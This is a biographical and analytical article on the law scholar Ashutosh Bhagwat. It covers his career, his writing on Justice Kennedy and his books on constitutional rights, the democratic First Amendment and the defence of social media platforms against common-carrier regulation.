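# Ashutosh Bhagwat: career and work of a First Amendment scholar

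## Education, clerkships and teaching career

Ashutosh Bhagwat is a constitutional law scholar and the Boochever and Bird Distinguished Professor of Law at the University of California, Davis, School of Law. He writes mainly about the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedoms of religion, speech, press, assembly and petition, and about the role of free speech in a democracy. His books include *The Myth of Rights* (2010) and *Our Democratic First Amendment* (2020), on what constitutional rights are for, and *Killing the Messenger* (2025), a defence of social media platforms. His early articles, written before free speech became his main subject, cover telephone competition, the death penalty, cloning and parking at train stations. He also helped run California's electricity grid for more than a decade.

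### From Yale to the Supreme Court

Bhagwat earned a bachelor's degree in history, summa cum laude, from Yale in 1986 and a law degree from the University of Chicago in 1990. At Chicago he was articles editor of the *University of Chicago Law Review*, according to his UC Davis School of Law faculty profile, *Ashutosh Bhagwat*.

Between the two degrees he worked for a year as a research assistant at the Federal Reserve Board, the body that heads the US central bank. *Before they were professors, they were us*, a profile in the Davis student newspaper, The California Aggie, places this job after law school. *Governor Brown Announces Appointments* (2017), from the Office of Governor Edmund G. Brown Jr., dates it to 1986 to 1987, which is almost certainly right. A US law degree normally takes three years, so a 1990 graduate would have started in 1987, one year after Yale. According to the governor's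 office, Bhagwat then clerked for Judge Richard Posner from 1990 to 1991 and for Justice Anthony Kennedy from 1991 to 1992, which left no free year after law school.

Posner, who died in November 2026, sat on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, one step below the Supreme Court. He helped found law and economics, which evaluates legal rules by the costs and incentives they create. Kennedy sat on the Supreme Court from 1988 to 2018 and wrote its majority opinion in *Citizens United* (2010), which allowed corporations to spend money on election advertising, according to MTSU's *Anthony Kennedy*.

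A Supreme Court clerk is usually a recent law graduate who works for one justice for a year. Clerks research the legal questions in a case, advise on which appeals the Court should hear, write memoranda before oral argument and draft parts of opinions. Bhagwat was 26 when he started, and one of 36 clerks. He told The California Aggie that clerks had most influence in technical cases, where "you could actually convince the justices", and much less in landmark cases, where the justices made sure to draft the opinions themselves. He also said that Kennedy encouraged clerks to come up with their own ideas, and that justices keep mentoring their former clerks in something like a family. This relationship is relevant to Bhagwat's later defence of Kennedy. Bhagwat kept in touch with several of the other clerks. Michael Dorf, who worked for Kennedy in the same year, later edited *Constitutional Law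 Stories* (2004), for which Bhagwat wrote a chapter.

From 1992 to 1994 Bhagwat practised appellate and regulatory law at Sidley & Austin in Washington. He left because teaching let him pick his own topics, and by his account the clerkship helped him get the job.

### Hastings and Davis

Bhagwat taught at UC Hastings College of the Law in San Francisco, now UC Law San Francisco, from 1994 to 2011. His courses covered antitrust, regulated industries, administrative law and constitutional law, according to California ISO's *Ashutosh Bhagwat named new chair of the ISO Board of Governors* (2021). He won the school's Rutter Award for Teaching Excellence in 2003. He is also a member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of US law.

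Bhagwat's interests shifted toward the First Amendment over his career, judging by the publication list kept by UC Davis School of Law. Only two of the fourteen articles listed from 1995 to 2003 have titles about speech or the media, while almost everything since he joined the Davis faculty in 2011 concerns the First Amendment in some way. But some of his earlier interests carried over. In 1999 he was writing about competition among telephone companies, the textbook example of common carriers, which are businesses that the law obliges to serve all customers alike. More than twenty years later, he took up the question of whether social media platforms are common carriers too.

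Bhagwat now holds the Boochever and Bird endowed chair at UC Davis School of Law, whose stated field is the study and teaching of freedom and equality. Charlie Bird, a 1973 graduate of the school, and his wife Charlotte funded it in honour of Bird's parents and of Robert Boochever, a justice of the Alaska Supreme Court and later a federal appeals judge. The gift is for research and teaching meant to "preserve and expand the virtues of freedom and equality", according to the school's *Professors Bennoune, Bhagwat and Dodge appointed to endowed chairs*. The holder has access to an endowment that supports research, teaching and service, according to the school's earlier announcement, *Professor Angela Harris Appointed as Boochever and Bird Chair*. Harris, Bhagwat's predecessor, is a scholar of critical race theory. The earlier holders were Alan Brownstein, a constitutional lawyer, and Cruz Reynoso.

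In mid-2019, Bhagwat signed an article as Martin Luther King, Jr. Professor of Law. By 2020, when UC Davis School of Law published *Professor Bhagwat's new book, Our Democratic First Amendment, is released*, he held both the King professorship and the Boochever and Bird chair. His current title is Boochever and Bird Distinguished Professor of Law.

### The electricity crisis and the grid board

Bhagwat's *Institutions and Long Term Planning* (2003) uses California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 as a case study in administrative law, the law of how government agencies work. The state had recently deregulated its electricity market, freeing the wholesale prices that utilities pay to generators but not the retail prices that households pay to utilities. It had also barred utilities from signing long-term contracts that would have fixed their costs. When wholesale prices rose, utilities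 paid $150, and soon $200 or $300, for power they had to sell for $65 (*The California Meltdown*, Harvard Magazine, 2001). They stopped paying their bills, suppliers grew wary of sending more power, and blackouts began.

In May 2011 Governor Jerry Brown appointed Bhagwat to the Board of Governors of the California Independent System Operator, the nonprofit corporation that runs the state's high-voltage grid and wholesale power market. The board's five members oversee planning and operations and approve budgets and market design, according to California ISO (2020). During Bhagwat's time on the board, the operator took on record amounts of renewable power and expanded a real-time market that trades electricity across the western states. He kept his professorship throughout. The seat paid $20,000 a year in 2017 and $40,000 by March 2020 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom Announces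 Appointments 3.4.20*, 2020).

Sources disagree on how many terms Bhagwat served on the California ISO board. California ISO described his 2020 reappointment as his third term, while Sangree (2020), in *Newsom Reappoints 2 CAISO Governors*, called it his fourth. Sangree's count fits better because the law school had described the 2017 reappointment as his third. Bhagwat's colleagues elected him chair from January 2022, and his last term ran to the end of that year. His total service comes to a little under twelve years, which RTO Insider's *CAISO Board Elects New Chair, Vice Chair* rounds up to twelve.

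### Some First Amendment terms

Bhagwat takes a few legal ideas for granted in his writing on speech. The First Amendment names only Congress, but courts apply it to every level of government, including city councils and state universities. They do not apply it to private people or companies, a limit called the state action doctrine. A student can bring a First Amendment claim against a state university that punishes them for an essay, but not against a newspaper that refuses to print it. The newspaper has its own First Amendment right to refuse. Exceptions to the doctrine are rare. The best known is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), in which the Supreme Court protected speech on the streets of a town that a private company owned.

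When government restricts speech, courts ask whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of what is said. A city that bans all loudspeakers after ten at night has a content-neutral law, which courts review fairly leniently. If the city bans only loudspeakers that carry election messages, the law is content-based, and a court will usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the city to show a compelling interest and means narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass this test. As Hudson recounts in *Justice Anthony Kennedy made his mark on First Amendment jurisprudence*, Kennedy went further, writing in separate opinions that content-based limits on political speech are unconstitutional without any need for the test. He wrote one of those opinions during Bhagwat's year as his clerk, in a 1991 case about a New York law on the money criminals make from books about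 their crimes.

### Writing about Kennedy

Bhagwat has written about his former boss, Justice Kennedy, at least four times, counting a short 2018 newspaper piece, *Kennedy: A Most Strident Moderate*. The earliest was *Justice Kennedy's Free Speech Jurisprudence* (Bhagwat and Struhar, 2014; Bhagwat's own citations date it to 2013), written with his teaching assistant, Matthew Struhar, for a symposium at McGeorge School of Law, where Kennedy once taught. Besides reading opinions, they tallied how all the sitting and recent justices had voted on First Amendment issues, and concluded that Kennedy was the most speech-friendly member of the Court.

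Other researchers reached much the same result by their own count, so the claim does not rest on a former clerk's word alone. Reporting on their work in May 2014, the New York Times called Kennedy the most reliable free speech vote on the Court at the time. *Free Expression, In-Group Bias, and the Court's Conservatives* reprints the detailed figures. Over 143 votes, Kennedy supported conservative speakers 67.7 percent of the time and liberal speakers 43.2 percent. Ruth Bader Ginsburg supported conservative speakers less often than he did, at 40.0 percent, but liberal speakers more often, at 53.2 percent. David Souter, who had retired by then, supported conservatives 51.1 percent of the time and liberals 60.3 percent. If the two rates are weighted equally, Souter's overall support for speakers was about level with Kennedy's, and he treated the two groups more evenly. Kennedy's lead over his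 sitting colleagues looks real, but much of it came from his votes for conservative speakers.

In *More Speech Everywhere*, Bhagwat (2019) tried to explain why Kennedy voted as the 2013 study had found. The article began as a talk and responds to *Justice Kennedy*, in which Chemerinsky (2019) argued that Kennedy was a free speech justice "only sometimes". Bhagwat centers the reply on the public forum, the legal category for government property where people have a strong presumptive right to speak.

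Bhagwat's argument starts with a 1992 case, also from his clerkship year, though he does not say whether he worked on it. The authorities that ran New York's airports had banned people from handing out literature or asking for money in the terminals. Five justices held that a terminal is not a public forum. They reasoned that traditional forums are places like streets and sidewalks, and that airports have not been around long enough to count. Government can also create a forum on purpose, they said, but an authority that bans speech has not done that. Bhagwat finds this close to circular and prefers the test Kennedy proposed in a separate opinion. Under that test, government must allow speech that is compatible with the ordinary uses of the place, given that narrower rules about time and manner can limit disruption.

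Bhagwat then traces the same instinct in cases about forums that are not physical places. In *Rosenberger* (1995), Kennedy treated a state university's fund for student printing costs as a forum and held that the university could not exclude a Christian magazine. In *Packingham* (2017), he wrote the opinion striking down a North Carolina law that kept sex offenders off social media, which he described as one of the most important places for people to exchange views. Bhagwat argues that *Forbes* (1998) also fits the pattern, even though Kennedy let a public television station leave a minor candidate out of a debate. He reasons that limiting who speaks can sometimes give the public more speech, because a debate with a dozen candidates leaves nobody time to say much, and a station that has to invite everyone may cancel the debate, as one in Nebraska did.

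On this reading, the cases share a trust in the audience. Kennedy thought that citizens could sort valuable speech from worthless speech without the government's help. Bhagwat largely agrees, and describes himself as "the only Democrat in the country who believes" that *Citizens United* was right. He reasons that if voters know who paid for an advertisement, they can decide how seriously to take it. But he rejects Kennedy's result in *Sorrell* (2011), which struck down a Vermont law against using doctors' prescription records to market drugs to them. He also concedes to Chemerinsky that *Garcetti* (2006), which denied protection to what public employees say as part of their jobs, is a problem. The concession matters because the article rests on a few chosen cases, so Bhagwat has to rely on the earlier count to show what Kennedy usually did.

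Bhagwat ends the talk with two principles that he thinks are correct but cannot reconcile. *Packingham* treats social media as the new public forum, but the forum rules were made for government property, and Facebook belongs to a private company. If courts extended *Marsh* to such companies, Facebook would have to carry hate speech, but if they treated it like a newspaper, it could remove whatever it liked. He expects the argument to last another quarter of a century.

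Bhagwat returned to Kennedy's trust in the audience in "Justice Kennedy's Free Speech Optimism", a chapter in the 2023 collection *The Rhetoric of Judging Well*. According to Mootz and Frank's *Introduction* to the book, the chapter argues that Kennedy protected speech that many people think corrodes democracy because he was confident that citizens could judge it for themselves. The editors call that confidence "perhaps naive". Bhagwat suggests that Kennedy was describing the citizens he hoped for, and that his opinions were partly an invitation to become them. This generous reading makes Kennedy hard to prove wrong, since evidence that voters are easily fooled would only show that they had not yet taken up the invitation. The same evidence would count for more against Bhagwat's own defence of *Citizens United*, which depends on voters being able to work out now whom to believe.

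## Two books on what constitutional rights are for

In his first two books, Bhagwat argues that Americans are wrong to see their constitutional rights mainly as personal freedoms to do as they like. *The Myth of Rights* (2010) covers rights in general, from free speech and religion to property and equal protection, while *Our Democratic First Amendment* (2020) covers only four clauses of the First Amendment. The two books give different accounts of what rights are for.

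### Rights as limits on government

The "myth" is the belief that a constitutional right entitles people to act as they please. According to UC Davis School of Law's description of *The Myth of Rights*, Bhagwat thinks the main purpose of rights is structural: they restrain government and so keep a proper balance between citizens and the state. This restraint also makes people freer, but he thinks rights protect personal freedom far less than most people suppose.

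Bhagwat used flag burning as an example in an interview with the magazine editor Martin Lasden, which Santos (2010) published under the same title as the book. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that government may not punish people for burning the American flag in protest. Bhagwat finds it hard to say why it is important for a person to be free to burn a flag. He would ask instead whether we trust the government to decide how people may protest against it, and he thinks the answer is no.

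A judge who starts from personal freedom must decide how much burning a flag matters to the protester, while a judge following Bhagwat's approach looks at the power the government is claiming. Suppose a city bans all outdoor fires during a drought. The protester loses the freedom to burn a flag just as completely as under a flag-burning law, yet few people would call the fire ban a violation of free speech. On the structural view, this is because the city is preventing fires, not choosing which protests to allow. A defender of the personal view could reply that fire safety is a better reason for the same loss of freedom, but that reply also depends on the government's reasons.

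Bhagwat had written about those reasons long before the book, in *Purpose Scrutiny in Constitutional Analysis* (1997), which is about how courts examine the purposes behind government action. *Judicial Review of Legislative Purpose* (Nelson, 2008) explains that modern constitutional law contains many limits on the reasons for which legislatures may pass certain laws, though judges were reluctant to enforce them for most of US history. Such limits fit the structural view well because they rule out certain reasons for acting and do not guarantee anyone the right to a particular activity.

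Motive tests are also hard to apply, because lawmakers can hide their reasons. Coenen (2025), who cites Bhagwat's article for its treatment of these tests, asks what a court should do when it strikes down a policy for its bad motive and the same lawmakers bring the policy back without mentioning the motive. Unless judges who rely on purpose have an answer, the right protects people only when legislatures fail to hide their motives.

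The structural view also limits what judges can demand of government. Lasden asked Bhagwat about an argument in *The Second Bill of Rights*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In Lasden's summary, the Bill of Rights protects citizenship as well as limiting government, and people who are starving, homeless or illiterate cannot take much part in democracy. Poverty could then be as real a barrier to taking part as a poll tax, and the Constitution might require government to relieve it.

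Bhagwat called this "not implausible". He said he favours such policies but does not think the Constitution requires them, and that Sunstein has more faith in government than he does. He also argued that welfare rights have no basis in the text or history, and that judges are not good at providing them. The last point is the strongest, since a court that ordered a state to end illiteracy would soon be setting school budgets. The textual argument is weaker coming from him because he defends a right of association that is not in the Constitution's text, though he can trace that right to the assembly clause.

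Bhagwat's theory needs more than distrust of government, because Americans let government tax, imprison and conscript people. He also has to explain which powers are especially dangerous. In the interview he said that the Constitution mostly avoids moral judgments and sets up structures that preserve popular sovereignty, or rule by the people. On that view, the especially dangerous powers would be those that officials could use to escape the people's control. *The Myth of Rights* has a chapter called "Free speech and self-governance", and Bhagwat spent much of the next decade on that subject.

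### From speech to association

Self-government theory is the view that speech is protected chiefly because citizens need it to govern themselves. In 2011 Bhagwat described it as the most widely accepted theory of free speech, and Abu El Haj (2022) cites him for that claim. Its classic statement is Justice Louis Brandeis's opinion in *Whitney v. California* (1927), the case Bhagwat covers in his chapter of *Constitutional Law Stories*.

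In *Associational Speech* (2011), Bhagwat argues that *Whitney* was really about association rather than speech. California had convicted Anita Whitney, a left-wing activist, of belonging to the Communist Labor Party, though she had never advocated violence herself. Both the majority, which upheld the conviction, and Brandeis wrote about assembly as well as speech. Bhagwat takes this as evidence that in 1927 the justices still saw the right to form groups as equal to the right to speak.

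Bhagwat argues that the Court lost sight of this idea in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). It held that Alabama could not force a civil rights organisation to reveal its members, but reasoned that groups deserve protection because they make advocacy more effective. Later courts therefore asked whether a law would interfere with a group's message. In 1984 the Supreme Court made the Jaycees, a civic organisation for young men, admit women, finding that this would not distort what the group said. In 2000 it let the Boy Scouts expel a gay assistant scoutmaster, finding that his presence would interfere with the organisation's message.

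Bhagwat partly reverses the relationship by arguing that one of the main functions of free speech is to help people form and maintain groups. He uses "associational speech" to mean speech that invites others to join the speaker, strengthens the ties within a group or tells outsiders what the group thinks. One example is a union organiser's speech urging workers to join.

Five years later Bhagwat extended the argument from association to the rest of the amendment. *The Democratic First Amendment* (2016) accepts self-government theory but calls it "radically incomplete", because courts and scholars had mostly ignored the press, assembly and petition clauses. With speech and the implied right of association, these make five rights that citizens need to use together.

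*Our Democratic First Amendment* grew out of this work. In the acknowledgments, Bhagwat lists the 2011 and 2016 articles among four that he revised for the book, which he began in early 2016. At first he thought that autumn's presidential election had changed everything. He later decided that it had only exposed older problems, and that citizens needed to take much the same steps as before.

### Five rights and one kind of citizen

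The book's central claim is that speech, press, assembly, association and petition are "cognate" rights, distinct but related and serving a common purpose. They work best in combination, for instance when an association drafts a petition and publicises it, according to the summary of the chapter *Cognate Rights and Democratic Citizenship* (2020). Another example is the Selma march of 1965, which Bhagwat discusses near the end of the book. Civil rights groups organised the march to Alabama's capital to petition the governor for voting rights, and reporters carried the news across the country. A law that protected only the speeches would not have covered most of what made the march effective.

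The introduction to *Our Democratic First Amendment* supports the claim with the amendment's text and drafting history. A semicolon separates the two clauses on religion from the other four. George Mason's draft, the source of most of James Madison's proposals, put assembly and petition in item fifteen, speech and the press in item sixteen, and religion in item twenty. The Senate combined religion with the other rights only in September 1789, shortly before Congress sent the amendments to the states.

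This is good evidence that religion was a separate subject. It is less clear that the other four clauses had a single purpose, since Madison first proposed speech and press in one sentence and assembly and petition in another. Bhagwat also argues from the nature of the rights. One person cannot be an assembly, most important petitions of the period were collective, and a free press exists to inform the public. Speech is harder to fit into this argument because people can speak alone and for themselves, so he relies heavily on the clause's placement beside the others.

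His main historical example is the fight over the Democratic-Republican societies of the 1790s, which he retells in *Why Association?* (2024). These were clubs of citizens who supported the French Revolution and opposed President George Washington's policies. The clubs elected leaders, chose their members and usually met once a month. Washington and his allies, who became the Federalist Party, objected to the clubs' existence as well as to their opinions. They thought voters should choose wise representatives and then mostly leave them to govern. In their view, a permanent club usurped the representatives' right to speak for the people. In a private letter, Washington called the societies "absurd", "arrogant" and "pernicious".

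The societies' defenders replied that the right of assembly protected them, and that citizens may organise against their government between elections. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a federal tax on whiskey. Washington blamed the societies, which had criticised the tax, and attacked them in a speech to Congress, and they disbanded. Thomas Jefferson, whose party had drawn support from the societies, won the presidency in 1800. Bhagwat sees this as the start of a more active model of citizenship.

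The episode shows that Americans disagreed about the First Amendment within three years of adopting it. It is weaker evidence of what the amendment originally meant, since Washington was as much a founder as Jefferson. Bhagwat can answer that Madison, who introduced the amendment in Congress, was on Jefferson's side. Bhagwat also said in 2011 that he did not claim his theory rested on original meaning, although he called the first half of his later book "The Framers' Democratic First Amendment".

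Chesney's *Democratic-Republican Societies, Subversion, and the Limits of Legitimate Political Dissent*, a history that Bhagwat relies on, describes 1794 as the Federalists' first concerted effort to make criticism of government illegitimate, and notes that they did not prosecute anyone. The societies needed the public to believe they had a right to exist, because even a court with Bhagwat's view of association could hardly have stopped the president from giving the speech that helped end them.

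Bhagwat also makes a more practical argument for groups, which does not depend on the founders. Politicians learn little from votes about what people want on any one issue, and elections are infrequent. For much of US history, most adults could not vote. Women and Black Americans could still take part in politics through associations, and groups with no political aim taught them the skills to do it. Many members of women's clubs learned to run meetings and speak in public, then campaigned for the vote.

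### Isolated audiences and the case for clubs

The second half of the book turns to the internet. According to the comments that accompany the publisher's description, it covers social media, false news, the decline of the mainstream press and what Bhagwat calls "siloing", in which people hear mainly from those who already agree with them. He discusses this alongside an older change, the decline of local clubs and civic organisations. The chapter *DeSiloing* (2020) follows American associations from the 1830s, when the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville marvelled at how many there were, to the present. Eight of its twenty-one pages refer to Robert Putnam, the political scientist who documented Americans' retreat from clubs and leagues in *Bowling Alone*.

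The remedy is to rebuild these groups. Bhagwat discusses book clubs and taverns as well as civic organisations. Such places can help because they do not sort people by party. Someone who joins a book club may end up arguing about schools or taxes with a person they would never follow online.

Bhagwat prefers this to censorship for two reasons, which he gives in his 2024 paper while explaining why US law protects even hate groups. First, if government silences some citizens, it shuts them out of the process that gives laws their democratic legitimacy. Second, as in the flag-burning argument, someone in government has to decide which groups or speech to ban. People on the left would fear that a conservative legislature or court might declare Black Lives Matter an extremist group, and people on the right have similar fears for militias. The protection does not extend to violence, since the Constitution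 protects only peaceable assembly and, in Bhagwat's view, groups that plan or commit violence have no right of association.

An obvious weakness of this remedy is that Americans have been leaving clubs for decades, and government cannot make them rejoin. Associations can also be silos themselves. Bhagwat defends their right to choose members, even when a religious group excludes gay people, because a group often needs shared beliefs to be effective. He can reply that this need arises mostly in groups organised around a belief, and that a book club has much less reason to exclude anyone.

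Bhagwat does not extend the right of association to businesses. He argues that people join companies as employees and shareholders, not as citizens, and that a company with a right to choose its associates could ignore the laws against discrimination in hiring. This fits awkwardly with his defence of corporate election spending in *Citizens United*, but the two positions are compatible if corporate speech is protected for the sake of the voters who hear it, which is close to the reason he gave.

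Michael Dorf, Bhagwat's fellow clerk, praised the book for turning to civil society instead of censorship. Abu El Haj takes a more critical view in her 2022 article *How the Liberal First Amendment Under-Protects Democracy*, which cites Bhagwat but is not a review of his book. Bhagwat draws on her earlier research on assembly, and both think that courts neglect political activity other than speech. But Abu El Haj also argues that courts protect speech too much in other areas, which stops elected legislatures from settling disputes about values. If she is right, Bhagwat's plan to add strong rights of assembly and petition to existing speech law would leave the overprotection of speech in place.

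Bhagwat accepts part of this argument. In the introduction he lists decisions that protected a cross burning, tobacco advertising and a politician's lie about a medal, and says they reflect too individualistic a view of rights but are not necessarily wrong. His rejection of *Sorrell*, the drug-marketing case, is consistent with that view. His best reply to the rest of the argument is that a legislature with more power over speech could use that power against its critics. This reply is convincing for political speech but much less so for tobacco advertising, where Abu El Haj's argument is stronger.

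### How the books fit together

The second book mostly applies the argument of the first. Bhagwat refers readers back to *The Myth of Rights* for the claim that the founders' generation saw rights as belonging to the people collectively, as a defence against distant rulers. But he now says that the core purpose of the free exercise clause was to protect individual dignity and conscience. This makes at least one important right a matter of personal freedom, which fits poorly with the earlier book.

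Bhagwat's emphasis also shifts from rights as limits on government power, in the 2010 book, to what citizens do together, which the 2020 book sees the rights of speech, press, assembly, association and petition as protecting. This makes Sunstein's objection harder to dismiss, because if these rights exist to produce active citizens, it matters whether citizens can read. Bhagwat can still answer that the Constitution stops government from obstructing citizens but does not oblige it to equip them, though that answer draws on the 2010 book's view of rights.

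The same is true of the most familiar objection to self-government theory, that it gives too little protection to art, science and private conversation. Alexander Meiklejohn, the philosopher most closely associated with the theory, eventually answered that people need literature and science to vote wisely. Bhagwat, more cautious in 2011, conceded that scientific papers and published literature have little or nothing to do with association, but said that the First Amendment clearly protects them anyway. He added that he was not offering a grand theory of free speech.

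He has since explained more fully how his theory covers private talk. People have to form opinions before they can express them in public, and they do this with family, friends and fellow club members. He would therefore protect cultural and personal groups as well as political ones, along with any noncommercial group that might one day turn to public affairs. The theory easily covers a conversation about a novel, but an abstract painting or a proof in pure mathematics is harder to include. If almost anything counts as preparation for citizenship, the theory no longer explains why some speech matters more than other speech.

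*The Myth of Rights* offers a simpler defence of the painting, which is that most people would not trust an official to decide which paintings are useful to citizens. A judge can protect the painting on that ground without pretending that it helps anyone to vote.

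## The defence of social media platforms

*Candides and Cassandras* (2018) examines how Supreme Court justices have reacted to new technology since John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005. Bhagwat wrote it three years before Florida and Texas passed laws on how social media platforms handle users' posts. He calls optimists about technology "Candides", after Voltaire's hero, and pessimists "Cassandras", after the Trojan princess who foresaw disasters. Few justices state such views outright, so he mostly infers them from whether a justice would let government regulate the technology.

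Bhagwat had only four cases to work with. In *Packingham*, all eight justices who took part voted to strike down the social media ban for sex offenders, but Samuel Alito, joined by Roberts and Clarence Thomas, rejected Kennedy's view of the internet as a public forum and argued that online anonymity gives government more reason to regulate. In *Brown* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, though Alito and Roberts worried that games might affect players in ways no earlier medium had. The other two cases, on swearing on television and on doctors' prescription records, concern new technology less directly. He classes Kennedy, Sonia Sotomayor, Ginsburg and Elena Kagan as Candides, Roberts and Alito as Cassandras, and Thomas, Stephen Breyer and Neil Gorsuch as uncertain.

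Bhagwat thinks the split has more to do with tolerance for disorder than with party, and he was "modestly (but only modestly) optimistic" that the Candides would prevail. His sample is small, and he discounts four justices' votes in the prescription case because they probably saw it as a dispute about business regulation. The Court's 2024 decision on platforms is a better test, and its results are mixed. Roberts sided with the platforms on the main constitutional question, while Gorsuch, whose relative youth had given Bhagwat some hope, joined Alito and Thomas against them. The article suggests a reason for Roberts's vote. Both cases that made Roberts look like a pessimist were about protecting children, and Bhagwat had wondered whether the Cassandras' fears extended beyond such cases.

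### Three attacks

*Killing the Messenger* (2025), which Cambridge University Press published open access, answers three groups of critics. Conservatives say platforms censor them, progressives say platforms spread lies and hatred, and privacy advocates object to how platforms collect and use personal data. Bhagwat's general reply in the introduction is that social media is the mirror in which Americans see problems they already had.

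The best-known conservative grievance is Twitter's ban on Donald Trump in January 2021. Bhagwat considers the evidence of systematic bias weak. In the last chapter, *Some Ways Forward*, he also doubts it on economic grounds, because platforms sell advertisers access to users and so profit from almost any speech that attracts users, whatever its politics. He accepts that people in tech probably lean left, but says the same of elite institutions generally. And Elon Musk has owned Twitter, now X, since 2022.

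The economic argument makes a policy of bias unlikely, but it does not rule out individual biased decisions. Bhagwat himself calls two decisions fiascos: labelling the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as misinformation, and suppressing a story about Hunter Biden's laptop just before the 2020 election. He uses them to show that platforms are bad at judging truth. Conservatives can reasonably ask why both mistakes went against them.

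Bhagwat answers the progressives mostly by pointing to dates. Political polarisation was already a major force in the 1990s, and he thinks Fox News, launched in 1996, has done more than social media to speed it up. Platforms became important only when smartphones spread after about 2010, and he finds it hard to believe that they had transformed the country by the 2016 election. A leaked Facebook study found that Instagram worsened teenage girls' feelings about their bodies, but he replies that magazines, fashion and Hollywood had contributed to the same problem for decades. He also compares today's alarm to earlier panics over printing, films, comic books and the early internet.

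The dates of these problems can show that social media did not create them, but not how much worse it has made them. Bhagwat says no one knows whether platforms have aggravated the problems, then concludes that they have done so modestly at most. He cannot know that the effect is modest if no one knows its size. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose 2022 essay in The Atlantic Bhagwat cites as the work of a serious critic, argues that the like and share buttons platforms added from 2009 made outrage spread faster. That could be true even though polarisation is older than Facebook. Past panics about new media do not show that current fears are unfounded either. The Catholic Church feared that printing would spread dissent, and Bhagwat acknowledges that the Reformation confirmed this fear.

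Bhagwat has better evidence on hate speech. All the major platforms ban it because it drives away users and advertisers. Twitter's advertising revenue fell by 59 percent between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. The book's fifth chapter, *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers*, attributes the fall to Musk's purchase and the rise in hate speech and pornography that followed. Bhagwat says some hate speech remains because there are so many posts and the term is hard to define. He points out that a religious condemnation of homosexuality may or may not count as hate speech, and that the same is true of an attack on that condemnation.

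Of the platforms' critics, Bhagwat concedes most to privacy advocates. In *Killing the Messenger*, he accepts that platforms' business practices compromise privacy, but argues that personal data funds services that users get free. He also cites a study by Ella Corren, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, of how often people use their rights under California's privacy law to see their data, delete it or stop its sale. In 2020, three-quarters of the 137 large firms she studied received fewer than 10,000 requests, or less than one for every thousand people whose data they held. Bhagwat suggests that people may care less about privacy than they say, or that they may care but not want the work of protecting it themselves. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but only the first would help the platforms' case.

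### Why platforms are not common carriers

The conservative remedy was to treat platforms like telephone companies. Thomas suggested this in a 2021 opinion, and Florida and Texas passed their laws the same year. Florida's law forbids platforms to ban politicians and journalists, while the Texas law forbids them to moderate posts by viewpoint. Bhagwat responded with two articles in the Journal of Free Speech Law, *Do Platforms Have Editorial Rights?* (2021) and *Why Social Media Platforms are not Common Carriers* (2022). The book's fourth chapter, *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, returns to both subjects.

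Thomas listed five possible marks of a common carrier: market power, a business that affects the public interest, work in transport or communications, special favours from government, and an offer to serve everyone. Drawing on the legal scholar Christopher Yoo, Bhagwat rejects the first four. Standard Oil was not a common carrier despite its monopoly power, and city inns had to serve all comers even though they had many competitors. The Supreme Court recognised in 1934 that "public interest" does not identify any particular kind of business. Broadcasters and cable companies work in communications under government licences or franchises, yet the Court has held that they are not common carriers.

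Offering to serve everyone cannot be enough either, or Walmart would be a common carrier. In 1976, a federal appeals court added the requirement that a common carrier transmit messages of the customer's own choosing. A telephone company does this, but Facebook removes some posts and decides how prominently to show the rest. Citron and Penney (2024), who have worked with social media companies for more than a decade, draw the same contrast. Thomas and the two states object to this selection, so in Bhagwat's words they argue that platforms "are common carriers because they are not common carriers".

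Adam Candeub, a law professor at Michigan State, argues instead that common carriers historically received legal privileges in return for serving the public, and that platforms also have a privilege in Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Bhagwat answers that Section 230 also protects platforms that remove offensive posts in good faith, so Congress can hardly have granted that protection in return for a promise not to moderate.

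All this shows that platforms are not common carriers now. But courts once disagreed about telephone companies as well, until Congress declared them common carriers in 1910. Bhagwat uses *Hurley* (1995) to explain why a legislature could not do the same to Facebook. Massachusetts courts had classed Boston's St Patrick's Day parade as a public accommodation, a business or service that must admit everyone, but the Supreme Court still let the organisers exclude a gay group. The Boy Scouts decision of 2000 followed the same reasoning. A legislature cannot remove a First Amendment right by changing a label, and *What's in a Name?* (Yoo, 2024) also makes this point. Whether platforms have such a right therefore matters more than the definition of a common carrier.

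Bhagwat also predicts that common carriage would destroy the platforms, because they would have to show legal pornography, Holocaust denial and terrorist propaganda on the same terms as everything else, and users and advertisers would leave. In *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?*, Eugene Volokh, a law professor who later endorsed the book, found a "plausible (though far from open-and-shut) argument" for a narrower rule that would bar platforms from discriminating by viewpoint in what they host. A rule limited to hosting would let Facebook keep Holocaust denial out of everyone's feed while leaving it on its author's page. This would prevent the spread of such material that Bhagwat describes, though some advertisers might still object.

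### What the Supreme Court decided

Tech trade associations challenged both state laws, and the Supreme Court ruled on them together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Kagan's majority opinion held that the First Amendment protects compiling and curating other people's speech. A platform keeps this right even if it carries nearly everything and excludes only a few posts, and the government may not override it in order to make public debate more balanced. Six justices joined these general principles, and five applied them to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Court thus answered yes, for these feeds, to the question in the title of Bhagwat's 2021 article.

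It did not strike down either law. The associations had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole, and all nine justices agreed that the lower courts had not analysed them properly. The majority did not mention common carriers, the subject of the 2022 article. Bhagwat reads the decision as implicitly rejecting that label for feeds, but accepts that states may be able to apply it to email and direct messages.

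The Court also left open how strict a test such laws must pass, and it did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. The second omission is a difficulty for Bhagwat, because he says elsewhere in the book that platforms' algorithms emphasise relevance to users. Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, wrote separately that how platforms use such technology "might have constitutional significance", as The Nation (2024) reported. Bhagwat predicts that the core of both laws will "certainly" be struck down. His prediction is fair for feeds with written rules against hate speech or nudity, but too confident for feeds that just show people more of what they click on.

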